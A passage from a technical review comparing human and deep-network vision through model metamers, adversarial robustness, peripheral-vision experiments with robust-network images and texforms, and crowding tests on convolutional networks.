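Adversarial training helped more. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks with different designs and perturbation sizes, and people recognised each network's metamers better than those of its standard counterpart. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit came from the adversarial perturbations and not just from exposure to noisy images. Even so, people recognised the late-stage metamers less well than photographs. The recognition scores also overstate how clear these metamers were, because a faint outline can be enough to choose between categories such as bicycle and bear.

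It isn't obvious why adversarial training should help at all. Let $H(x)$ be the images that people cannot tell from $x$, and $C_{\text{net}}(x)$ the images to which the network gives the same label as $x$. A network that resists every imperceptible attack satisfies

$$H(x) \subseteq C_{\text{net}}(x)$$

The metamer test concerns different sets. If $M(x)$ contains the network's metamers for $x$ at some stage, and $C_{\text{people}}(x)$ the images that people put in the same category as $x$, the network passes when

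$$M(x) \subseteq C_{\text{people}}(x)$$

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to image changes that people don't notice. To pass the metamer test, a network must respond differently to images that people can tell apart. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Across 26 vision networks, those more robust to adversarial attack had more recognisable final-stage metamers (correlation 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, this result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, but robustness clearly does not determine recognisability.

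Two variants of AlexNet, an older network, show this more directly. Networks usually shrink their internal maps by skipping positions, and if they don't blur the map first, fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, an error called aliasing. The first variant reduced aliasing. The second began with fixed filters modelled on V1 and had noise added to their responses during training. Both resisted attack about equally well, and better than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised the first variant's metamers much more easily. This advantage was mostly at intermediate stages, and the first variant's final-stage metamers improved little.

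### Robust and non-robust features

The usual account of why inverted images from robust networks look like objects comes from two papers of 2019. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale the feature so that its average is zero. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

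$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, so it does not discourage non-robust features.

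To show that these features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as something else, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also identifies real cats.

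A little visible information could have leaked into that dataset, since the perturbation may make a picture look very slightly more like its new class. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. The visible features were now misleading, so a network that relied on them would do badly on real photographs. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7 per cent of real photographs correctly.

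They also used feature inversion to make training data. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until the second-to-last layer of a robust network responded as it did to the photograph. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images resisted attacks on the original test images fairly well. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the new network classified ordinary photographs well but had almost no resistance to attacks. So robustness can come from the training images, if they contain mainly the features that a robust network uses.

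Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the inverted images directly. They also started from one photograph and altered it until the response of the network's second-to-last stage closely matched its response to a second photograph. The result usually still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but it looked like the second when they used a robust one, even for kinds of object that the network had not seen in training.

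A simplified case explains part of the difference. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the shortest change to the image that moves the feature by an amount $c$ has length

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|c|}{\|w\|_2}$$

In a standard network, small changes to an image can change the activations a lot, so the search can match the target without visibly changing the image. Adversarial training penalises features that change so easily, so matching the target then requires a large change to the image. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how far the image could move from its starting point. The standard network's activations came close to the target within a small limit, while the robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in its training.

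The result also holds without this kind of search. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a second, simple network to turn activations back into pictures. Its reconstructions were better from a robust network than from standard ones.

The formula doesn't explain why the large change should look like an object, since an image can also change a great deal and remain meaningless. Engstrom and colleagues argue that training a network to ignore perturbations that people ignore encourages it to use the features that people use. Their argument is plausible, but the two set conditions don't establish it, and it doesn't predict which robust networks have the most recognisable metamers.

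Researchers dispute the division into robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a standard network's features may be less foreign to people than its metamers suggest.

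### Metamers that other networks recognise

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of these networks could not recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 either, but they did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

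A second network trained on the same photographs for the same task also fails to recognise the metamers, so much of the mismatch with people is specific to the individual network rather than a general difference between people and machines. Each network ignores some differences between images that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and these vary from network to network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities rather than replace them with new ones, because other networks are better at recognising the metamers of adversarially trained networks.

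People might have such peculiarities too. Feather and colleagues think their results count against treating these peculiarities as a general property of recognition systems, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. Those reductions show that a recognition system can have fewer of them, but they don't establish how many a person has.

If the peculiarities of single networks spoil the images, matching several networks at once should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusted one image to match each network in turn, ten steps at a time, cycling through the group for 40,000 steps in all. They matched stages about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the way through each network. One group contained four convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image.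 Another contained four transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. Other groups contained robust networks of each type.

At the late stage, single networks gave unrecognisable images, while the group of convolutional networks gave recognisable ones. Transformers did not benefit in the same way. Standard transformers gave images that looked neither natural nor recognisable, and robust ones gave images that looked natural but scored poorly for recognisability. Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability by whether networks gave the metamer the same label as the photograph, and judged its appearance with nine image measures. They did not test people, so the claim that the robust transformers' images look natural is an untested prediction.

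The improvement also has a less interesting explanation. An image that matches every network must belong to the metamer sets of all of them:

$$M_{\text{group}}(x) = M_1(x) \cap M_2(x) \cap \dots \cap M_n(x)$$

Each added network can only shrink this set, and with enough networks it would contain little besides near-copies of the photograph. One would therefore expect better images even if no single network had become more like a person. The transformers' failure is more informative, because using them required just as many matches but did not bring the same benefit.

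### Letting people's answers steer the search

Nobody can compute how each pixel affects the activity in a person's visual system, so an experimenter can't synthesise human metamers by the same method. In *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used a network to determine the ways in which an image could change, and people's answers to determine how far it could change.

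They used a robust ResNet-50 because earlier work had found that its metamers suited people best. At an early, a middle and a late stage they computed how strongly each pair of filters responded together, summed over all positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Like texture statistics, these numbers discard where things are. From 1,000 photographs, Kamao and colleagues then extracted the main independent ways in which the numbers vary, and kept three for each stage.

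Eight people held their gaze on a central mark while three images appeared one after another, 4, 8 or 12 degrees away. The first two were a photograph and an altered version of it, in either order, and the observer said which of the two the third image repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and one mistake made it larger. This procedure settles at the size of change that people detect 70.7 per cent of the time. When adjusting the alteration, the program ignored trials in which an eye tracker showed that the observer had looked away.

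People were least sensitive to changes in the early-stage features. Kamao and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations, relative to how much that feature varies between photographs:

| Stage of the network | Threshold at 4 degrees | Threshold at 8 degrees | Threshold at 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

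The large gap between the first row and the others is partly an artefact, because the chosen features account for very different shares of the variation at each stage. However, the early-stage images at threshold also differed most from the originals on four measures, so the order is probably right. Thresholds for the early and middle stages rose between 4 and 8 degrees of eccentricity and then levelled off. Late-stage thresholds did not differ reliably between any two eccentricities.

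This result is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that early-stage metamers were the easiest to recognise, because the two experiments looked for opposite mismatches. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people see but that don't change the network's response, and at an early stage there are very few differences of that kind. Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that people miss but that do change the network's response, which are common at an early stage. A network stage that matched human vision would have to pass both tests.

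MAME depends less on the network than ordinary synthesis does, because a person sets each limit. But the network still determines which directions are tested, and nine features, each increased and decreased, cover very little of the space of possible images. Kamao and colleagues add that sensitivity to early features may depend on the picture, in which case directions averaged over 1,000 photographs would work poorly for the early stage. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) also relies on people's judgements, but tests memory for whole scenes. A generated scene counts as a metamer if someone who has seen the original takes it for the same scene.

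### What a failed or successful match shows

Even one well-matched image that people cannot recognise shows that the network, at that stage, discards something people use. The brain may still have the features the network computes. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing. There is good evidence that people use averages of sound over time, but speech synthesised from those averages alone is unintelligible, so people evidently use other information as well.

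One unrecognisable image does not show what most of a network's metamers look like. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that uses no gradients and finds images further from the original photograph than ordinary metamers. For late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised ordinary metamers. A late stage's response is therefore compatible with both recognisable and noise-like images, and the search method affects which kind an experimenter finds. The noise-like images still count against the network as a model of human vision, because it responds to them as it does to the photograph.

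A successful match supports a much weaker conclusion. A model that discards no information always passes, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. A network can also pass because the search happened to find its more recognisable metamers, or because 16 categories are easy to tell apart. Even if every metamer were recognisable, that would show only that the network keeps enough information for people to name the object. The network and the person could still extract that information in quite different ways. Feather and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the brain may represent an object's pose and identity separately and use whichever it needs, rather than discard pose to recognise the object.

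Harrington and Deza's comparison of performance curves in the periphery is stricter, but it too tests which information a network and a person lose, not the mechanism behind the loss. If two networks both pass, experimenters need other images to choose between them, such as images designed to make the networks respond differently.

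## Peripheral oddball and matching tests of images from a robust network

An image synthesised to match a late stage of a robust network usually looks like a scrambled version of the object in the original photograph. People who look straight at the two images can easily tell which is which. Harrington and Deza asked whether they still can when both images lie in the periphery. If the network scrambles a picture much as peripheral vision does, people should find the two images harder to tell apart the further they are from the point of gaze. Their accuracy should also fall as it does for texforms, which come from a model of peripheral vision.

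In symbols, let $h_r(x)$ be the response of a person's visual system to image $x$ at eccentricity $r$, and let $x_g$ be the image synthesised from model $g$. The perceived difference between them is

$$\delta(g; r) = \|h_r(x) - h_r(x_g)\|$$

and Harrington and Deza predicted that

$$\delta(\text{robust}; r) = \delta(\text{texform}; r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

Nobody can calculate $h_r$, so the experiments measured how accurately people told the images apart. Accuracy rises with $\delta$, but only between chance and 100 per cent, and these limits matter a good deal.

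### Three sets of synthesised images

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose categories are merged into nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog class covers 118 of the original categories and the frog class only three. Harrington and Deza therefore took 100 test photographs from each class, in case people find differences easier to see in dogs than in fish.

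They used two ResNet-50 networks, one robust and one standard, from the work on robust features by Ilyas, Engstrom and their colleagues. For each photograph and each network, they started from two noise images and matched the second-to-last layer. This gave 1,800 "robust images" and 1,800 "standard images". Using existing networks made the results easier to relate to the earlier work, but they compared only one network of each kind. Feather and colleagues found that robust networks differ in how recognisable their metamers are, so another robust network might give a different curve.

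Harrington and Deza made texforms from the same photographs, again with two noise images each. A few photographs did not render properly, which left 894. For another 18 photographs, 12 of dogs and 6 of cats, the two noise images produced identical texforms. They discovered this only after the experiment and left those photographs out of the texform analysis.

Even so, the set of pictures is far larger than in the earlier metamer experiments, where Freeman and Simoncelli used four photographs and Wallis and colleagues used 20. A few unusual pictures are therefore very unlikely to have produced the results.

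### Matching the strength of the distortion

Texforms can be mild or severe, depending on two software settings, the scaling $s$ and the position $z$ of the assumed point of gaze outside the picture. If the texforms were much milder than the robust images, people would find them harder to detect for that reason alone, and we could learn little about the kind of scrambling from the two curves.

Harrington and Deza therefore adjusted the settings with DISTS, a measure of image similarity that Keyan Ding and colleagues published in 2020. DISTS runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, then compares each filter's average response over the whole picture and how closely the two images' responses vary together from place to place. Because of the averages, two photographs of the same gravel count as similar even if their stones don't line up, whereas a pixel-by-pixel comparison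 would give a large error.

The tuning used 45 photographs, five from each class. Harrington and Deza measured how far each robust image was from its photograph and took the average. They then made texforms at many settings and looked for the pair that came closest to the same average:

$$(s^{*}, z^{*}) = \arg\min_{s,z} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, x_{\text{robust}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, x_{\text{texform}}(s,z))\big] \Big|$$

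Here $Q$ is the DISTS score. The search yielded a scaling of 0.5 and a horizontal gaze position of 640 pixels, and all the texforms in the experiment used these settings.

Both scores in this formula measure distance from the photograph. The formula does not include the distance between a robust image and its texform, so the tuning equalizes the average amount of distortion but does not constrain the kind.

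### Two tasks in the corner of the eye

Twelve MIT undergraduates took part. All had at least 20/20 vision, unaided or with contact lenses, and none knew about metamers or adversarial images. Each spent six hours on the experiment over two to six days, using a chin rest to keep their head still.

In the oddity task, the observer looks at the centre of the screen for a second. Three images then appear in the periphery, one after another, for 100 milliseconds each, with half-second blanks between them. The observer has up to 4.5 seconds to pick the odd one out.

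In the matching task, a two-alternative forced choice, observers see a template at the point of gaze for 100 milliseconds. A second later, two candidates appear in the periphery for 100 milliseconds, one on each side, and observers have two seconds to pick the one that matches. They must compare an image they saw directly with images in the periphery, whereas in the oddity task they compare only peripheral images. All observers did the oddity task first, so that nobody had looked directly at an image before seeing it in the periphery.

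Harrington and Deza's observers could succeed at both tasks by noticing any difference between the images, without having to identify what they showed. Feather and colleagues instead had people name an object, which they could do even from a badly distorted picture.

Each task had two kinds of trial. Some compared a photograph with an image synthesised from it, and others compared two images synthesised from the same photograph but different noise. Harrington and Deza mixed the two kinds to make the tasks harder, so that scores would not bunch at 100 per cent, and to get two curves for each set of images.

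Harrington and Deza also mixed the robust and standard images at random but showed the texforms in separate sessions. Many of the synthesised images in the network sessions therefore looked like noise, which may have changed how observers judged the robust images. The order of the sessions varied, which balances the effect of practice but not this possible effect.

They told observers to keep looking at the centre, but list no eye tracker. They argue correctly that 100 milliseconds is too short for an eye movement during a single image, but the half-second blanks would let an observer look towards the place where the next image was about to appear, if it was the same place each time. Observers can't have done this often, or they would have spotted the robust images easily at every eccentricity. Occasional peeking would make the measured decline too shallow for both the robust images and the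 texforms.

The flat screen also introduces a small error, because a picture with a fixed number of pixels takes up a smaller angle towards the edge of the screen, where it is further from the eye and seen at a slant. Given the screen's dimensions, a picture nearly 7 degrees wide in the middle would be about 5 degrees wide at an eccentricity of 30 degrees. This shrinking may explain part of the fall in accuracy, though it too applies to all three sets of images.

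### How far luck can move a score

Every observer completed 72 oddity trials and 80 matching trials for each set of images, each kind of comparison and each eccentricity. If an observer guesses with probability $p$ of being right, about 95 per cent of scores over $n$ trials lie within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the oddity task, $p$ is 1/3 and $n$ is 72, which gives 33.3 per cent plus or minus 10.9 points. Pooling all 12 observers gives 864 trials and a much smaller margin.

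| Task | Chance | Trials, one observer | Margin | Trials, 12 observers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddity | 33.3% | 72 | ±10.9 points | 864 | ±3.1 points |
| Matching | 50% | 80 | ±11.0 points | 960 | ±3.2 points |

A group average of 42 per cent in the oddity task means that at least some observers can see a difference, although any one observer with that score may well be guessing.

The pooled margins treat all the trials as independent, which is reasonable if everyone is guessing. Elsewhere on the curve, some observers will be better than others, and 12 people are a small sample. Suppose the group scores 60 per cent in the oddity task and the observers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin is then about

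$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{12} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{864}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points, twice the 3.3 points that independent trials would give. Harrington and Deza drew their error bars by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times and taking the range that contains 95 per cent of the averages. They do not specify whether they resampled whole observers or single trials. Only resampling observers would include the differences between people.

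A pooled score at chance also leaves room for a little ability. If observers notice the difference on a fraction $k$ of oddity trials and guess on the others, their accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2k}{3}$$

so 3.1 points above chance corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.05. An observer group that noticed the difference once in 20 trials could look as if it were guessing.

### What people could tell apart

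Harrington and Deza present the results as curves, on an axis marked from 5 to 30 degrees, without a table of scores. The pattern was the same in both tasks:

| Images | Photograph against synthesised image | Two synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Near-perfect at all eccentricities | Near chance at all eccentricities |
| Robust | Falls with eccentricity, towards chance | Falls with eccentricity |
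| Texforms | Falls much as for robust images | Falls much as for robust images |

They estimate that people can no longer tell robust images from photographs slightly above 30 degrees of eccentricity. The marked eccentricities end at 30, so this estimate appears to extrapolate a little beyond the measurements. The separate plots for each of the 12 observers show the same trends. This matters because a group average can fall gradually even when each person's accuracy drops suddenly, if the drops come at different eccentricities.

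Earlier measurements make it plausible that the difference disappears at 30 degrees. For scene-like pictures, Wallis and colleagues found a critical scaling of 0.22, which at 30 degrees gives a pooling region 6.6 degrees wide, almost exactly the nominal width of these images. If the rule holds that far out (they tested only to about 13 degrees), people should miss any rearrangement that preserves the texture statistics of the whole picture. Robust images seem to preserve enough of these statistics to go unnoticed, unlike standard images. But this is a rather lenient test, because a model of the periphery could be wrong about everything smaller than the whole picture and still pass.

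Uncertainty in the scores also limits how precisely the two falling curves can be compared. Near 60 per cent in the oddity task, the margin of error for the difference between two pooled scores is about 4.6 points if all trials are independent, and about 16 points for a single observer. Harrington and Deza overlaid the curves and found them similar, but did not report testing whether the difference was smaller than a stated amount, so moderate differences remain possible.

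The experiment did not compare the mistakes of people and machines, although Deza describes the finding in MIT News as showing that they make the same kinds of mistakes. No network took part in either task, and the curves show only how often people made mistakes at each eccentricity. Comparing individual mistakes would at least require checking whether people miss the robust version and the texform of the same photographs. In the same article, Wallis more cautiously called the results for the two sets of images "qualitatively similar".

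### Image scores and classifiers

Harrington and Deza recognised that many different distortions could produce the same accuracy. To narrow the possibilities, they compared the images with two measures. One was DISTS again, and the other was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

They calculated both of them at full resolution, to represent the fovea, and after blurring the image and halving its size three times, to represent the periphery. This reduces an image 256 pixels wide to a width of 32 pixels.

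Robust images and texforms had similar scores on both measures at both resolutions. The standard images were much less like the photographs according to DISTS. Robust images had a slightly larger mean squared error than texforms. Harrington and Deza took this as a sign that the robust network models the periphery better than the texform model does, because it discards more detail without making the images look more different.

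The reasoning resembles the argument for a larger critical scaling, but mean squared error does not measure how much information a model discards. Shifting a striped picture sideways by half a stripe can produce a very large error while losing almost no information. The two sets of images have similar DISTS scores when compared with the photographs, but this is not independent evidence, because Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings to make those scores match. Shrinking the image simulates only blur, which accounts for a small part of peripheral loss.

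They also had both networks classify images from two of the nine classes. These are the percentages that each network classified correctly:

| Images | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85 | 97 |
| Standard images | 0 | 97 |
| Robust images | 85.5 | 71 |
| Texforms | 59 | 36.5 |

Each network classified the images made to match its own features as well as it classified photographs, which is expected if the synthesis worked. The robust network misclassified every image made to match the standard network's features. Feather and colleagues found something similar when they showed one standard network's metamers to other networks.

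The texform result is more interesting because neither network generated the texforms. The standard network was better on photographs, but the robust network was well ahead on texforms. It evidently relies more on coarse layout and texture, which texforms keep. However, Harrington and Deza had chosen texforms as distorted as the robust network's images, which may have helped it. Testing both networks on texforms at several settings, with more than two classes, would show how much of the advantage depends on that choice.

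### No room for a slope

Harrington and Deza conclude that the standard network is a poor model of the periphery because its images show no effect of eccentricity. But the scores for standard images could not have shown one, because people were already almost perfect at telling a standard image from the photograph and near chance at telling two standard images apart.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the ceiling can hide a decline. In a standard two-choice task, accuracy depends on the sensitivity $d'$ as

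$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that every distortion becomes half as visible between 5 and 30 degrees. An image that starts with a $d'$ of 2 falls to 1, and accuracy falls from 92 to 76 per cent. An image that looks like noise might start at 6 and fall to 3. Accuracy then falls from almost 100 to 98 per cent, which would look like a flat line. Eccentricity affects both images equally, yet only one of them appears to depend on it.

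Harrington and Deza mixed the two comparisons partly to avoid such ceiling effects, but this did not work for the standard images. A fairer test would make the standard images less obvious. Experimenters could match an earlier stage of the standard network, or blend each standard image with its photograph until people score about 90 per cent at 5 degrees. If accuracy then stayed at 90 per cent out to 30 degrees while it fell for the robust images, a ceiling effect would not explain the difference in slope.

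The scores are still evidence against the standard network, regardless of how they change with eccentricity. People could distinguish its images from photographs at every eccentricity tested, so the network discards information that even the far periphery retains.

People could hardly tell apart two images synthesised from the standard network, even at 5 degrees, presumably for the same reason that two patches of white noise are hard to tell apart. By that measure, the standard network would be an excellent model of the periphery, so relying only on comparisons between synthesised images can be misleading.

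### Equally visible, but not necessarily alike

Harrington and Deza argue that if texforms capture some aspect of peripheral vision, then robust images must capture it too, because people find both equally hard to detect. This doesn't follow. Suppose a robust image $x_R$ and a texform $x_T$ are both at perceived distance $\delta$ from the photograph. The distance between them can then be anything in the range

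$$0 \le \|h_r(x_R) - h_r(x_T)\| \le 2\delta$$

The robust image and the texform may look identical to each other, or they may look more different from each other than either does from the photograph. For example, a photograph with a slight red tint and one with a slight green tint could be equally hard to tell from the original, even though the tints are different distortions. The robust image and the texform must look alike only when $\delta$ reaches zero, around 30 degrees in this experiment, where both also look like the photograph.

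The direct test would be to put a robust image and its texform in the same oddity trial, but Harrington and Deza did not report this comparison. They did feed the output of one model into the other, for instance by making a texform from a robust image instead of a photograph. If both models scramble pictures in the same way, the second should change the first one's output very little. The results looked much alike for a picture of a turtle and somewhat less alike for a cat. Harrington and Deza say that establishing the relationship would require further experiments with people.

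The DISTS tuning adds to the difficulty because it made equal detectability likely from the start. Some matching was necessary, since without it a difference between the curves could mean that one set of images was more distorted. But DISTS does not predict how the visibility of a distortion changes across the visual field, so the two curves could still have started together and then separated.

The tuning also did not take into account how much two images synthesised from the same photograph differ. The curves for those pairs, which depend on the variety of images that each model allows, also fell in a similar way. The tuning explains this part of the agreement least, which makes the resemblance harder to dismiss as a product of the design, though it does not prove that the distortions are the same.

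Harrington and Deza also answer the objection that the texforms should have changed with eccentricity, as the pooling regions of the underlying model do. They say they wanted to measure how the visibility of a fixed image changes across the visual field. Images adjusted to fool people at every eccentricity would have kept performance at chance throughout, leaving nothing to compare with the robust images. They also were not trying to build a full model of the periphery from a robust network, which has no point of gaze and applies the same filters across the whole image.

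This reply seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the slope. Only the observer's vision changes as the robust image moves outwards, so the fall in accuracy comes from human peripheral vision. The network determines the kind and size of the distortion, and the question is how many other distortions would have become harder to detect in the same way.

### Distortions that fade anyway

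With images of fixed size, almost any distortion that is visible but not overwhelming at 5 degrees would probably become harder to detect farther into the periphery. Acuity falls with eccentricity, so any change confined to fine detail must eventually become invisible. Crowding and pooling also hide changes in the position of larger features.

Harrington and Deza used image scores to address this problem, but the scores cannot replace testing another distortion in the experiment. Experimenters could add blur, random noise or small local displacements to the same photographs, then adjust the strength until people detected each change equally often at 5 degrees. If accuracy for all of them fell along the same curve, the agreement between texforms and robust images would reveal little about either. The evidence for a shared kind of scrambling would be much stronger if only texforms and robust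 images followed that curve.

Kamao and colleagues provide the closest later evidence. In their experiment, changes to an image had to be larger at 8 degrees than at 4 for people to notice them, whether the changes were to the early or the middle features of a robust ResNet-50. Changes to two quite different sets of features therefore became harder to notice with eccentricity. This supports the objection that a fall in performance with eccentricity is not, by itself, evidence for the particular stage whose features Harrington and Deza matched.

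But the late-stage result supports Harrington and Deza. Kamao and colleagues took their late features from the second-to-last layer, the same layer that Harrington and Deza matched, and found no reliable change in threshold between any two eccentricities. Harrington and Deza kept that layer's response nearly constant and let the picture change in other ways, while Kamao and colleagues changed features computed from the response. Farther into the periphery, people gradually stopped noticing the changes Harrington and Deza allowed but continued to notice the ones Kamao and colleagues made, as would be expected if the layer contains roughly what peripheral vision retains.

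The evidence is only suggestive. Kamao and colleagues tested only up to 12 degrees, well short of the eccentricity at which Harrington and Deza's observers approached chance. Their main experiment also did not include texforms or a standard network, whose late features might behave the same way. However, they tracked their observers' gaze, so peeking probably doesn't explain why they found no effect of eccentricity.

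### Replication and brain recordings

Harrington and Deza presented an earlier version of the experiment at a 2021 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication since, with new observers or with other robust networks. Testing other robust networks would be especially useful, because it would show whether the similarity to texforms is a general result of adversarial training or specific to this network.

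Harrington and Deza also announced work using magnetoencephalography (MEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). MEG measures the brain's weak magnetic fields and can follow its activity from one millisecond to the next. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen and shows where activity occurs. The researchers acknowledged that the recordings might show no particular response to the robust images, and no results seem to have appeared.

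Such recordings could address the gap in the behavioural argument. If robust images and texforms lose the same information as the periphery, both should produce nearly the same pattern of activity as the photograph in the visual areas that do the pooling, such as V2, at eccentricities where people cannot tell them apart. At smaller eccentricities, where people do see a difference, experimenters could check whether the two change the pattern in the same way, which accuracy alone cannot show.

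The choice of images would matter as much as the method. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robust and standard networks for hearing predict fMRI responses to natural sounds almost equally well. If the same is true of vision, brain recordings made with ordinary photographs could not show which kind of network is closer to the brain. Harrington and Deza's synthesised images would work better because the two networks respond quite differently to many of them.

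## Recognition in clutter by people and by networks

Harrington and Deza did not test whether a network fails where people fail. Crowding allows a more direct comparison of people and networks, because vision scientists have measured how crowding depends on spacing, eccentricity, size and colour. If a network recognises objects as people do, neighbouring objects should interfere with its recognition in similar ways.

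### Running a crowding experiment on a network

Experimenters usually train the network on single letters or digits, then test it on the same targets with flankers. They vary the flankers' number, distance, size, colour and direction from the target. They take the answer from the network's own label scores, or train a small classifier, called a readout, to extract it from the activations of one stage. The cost of crowding at spacing $d$ is

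$$C(d) = P_{\text{alone}} - P_{\text{flanked}}(d)$$

where $P$ is the proportion of targets identified correctly. In people, $C$ falls to about zero beyond Bouma's critical distance.

An ordinary network has no point of gaze, so experimenters treat the middle of the image as the fovea and measure eccentricity from there in pixels. There is little reason to expect the network to do worse away from the middle unless the experimenter degrades the image there.

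### Digits and letters with flankers

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten even digits. Accuracy fell when flankers moved closer and when there were two instead of one, but it didn't depend on eccentricity. The networks therefore didn't show the link between spacing and eccentricity in Bouma's rule.

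In people, similar objects cause more crowding than dissimilar ones, but the networks' results were mixed. Odd digits interfered more than unfamiliar handwritten characters, but letters in decorative typefaces interfered most, despite looking least like the digits. Those letters contain about twice as many white pixels, and Volokitin and colleagues think their many edges activate more filters.

The images were also very coarse. For the ordinary networks, they were reduced from 1,920 pixels wide to 60, which shrank each digit to less than four pixels. A first-stage filter five pixels wide could cover a whole digit and part of its neighbour, so poor resolution may explain some of the interference.

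Networks trained on crowded digits learned the arrangement they were trained on, but did not learn to separate a target digit from the flankers around it. Networks trained with flankers 120 pixels from the target recognised that arrangement better than they recognised single digits. When the flankers were moved out to 240 pixels, which would make the task easier for a person, accuracy fell below the level for single digits.

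Volokitin and colleagues also tested a model with a point of gaze. It takes 11 crops around the middle of the picture, from 60 pixels wide to the full 1,920, and reduces them to the same size, so it represents the middle in much finer detail. The model recognised flanked digits near the middle and failed further out, roughly as people do. It also recognised central digits pasted into photographs of places. But when the experimenters rescaled the crops to contribute equally, distance from the middle no longer affected recognition. The model may have favoured whatever was nearest the middle, an objection that Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) raise in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*.

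Lonnqvist and colleagues trained larger networks (VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and a relative of AlexNet) on photographs of ruins and neighbourhoods and on eight letters, always 56 pixels to one side of the image's centre. In the tests, one or two flankers appeared 25 to 45 pixels from the target, in black or white and in two sizes. Most tests also reduced the image's resolution towards the edges.

Flankers impaired all three networks, but to very different degrees. The AlexNet relative identified 97 per cent of single letters at full resolution, but 35 per cent or fewer with one flanker, even a distant one. Its accuracy rose so slowly with the flanker's distance that, by extrapolation, crowding would end only at 218 pixels, almost the width of the image. DenseNet identified 96 per cent of single letters and about 92 per cent with one flanker, but with two flankers it did not reach its single-letter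 accuracy at any spacing tested.

The spacings ran from 0.45 to 0.80 of the target's eccentricity. Only the two shortest fall within Bouma's original factor of one half, and none falls within the more recent average of 0.30, so people should show little crowding over most of this range. The experiment shows that flankers affect networks from farther away than they affect people, but it provides little evidence about how networks behave at the spacings where people have the most trouble.

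| Human crowding | The networks tested by Lonnqvist and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ends beyond a certain fraction of eccentricity | Usually weakened with distance, but only slightly |
| Depends little on letter size | Depended on size, in different directions for different networks |
| Stronger when flankers have the target's colour | No consistent effect of colour |
| People often report a flanker instead of the target | Errors named the flanker hardly more often than any other letter |
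| The flanker further from the point of gaze interferes more | The flanker nearer the middle interfered more |
| Worse above the point of gaze | Usually worse in the lower half of the image |
| Worse along the line through the target and point of gaze | The same, but weakly |

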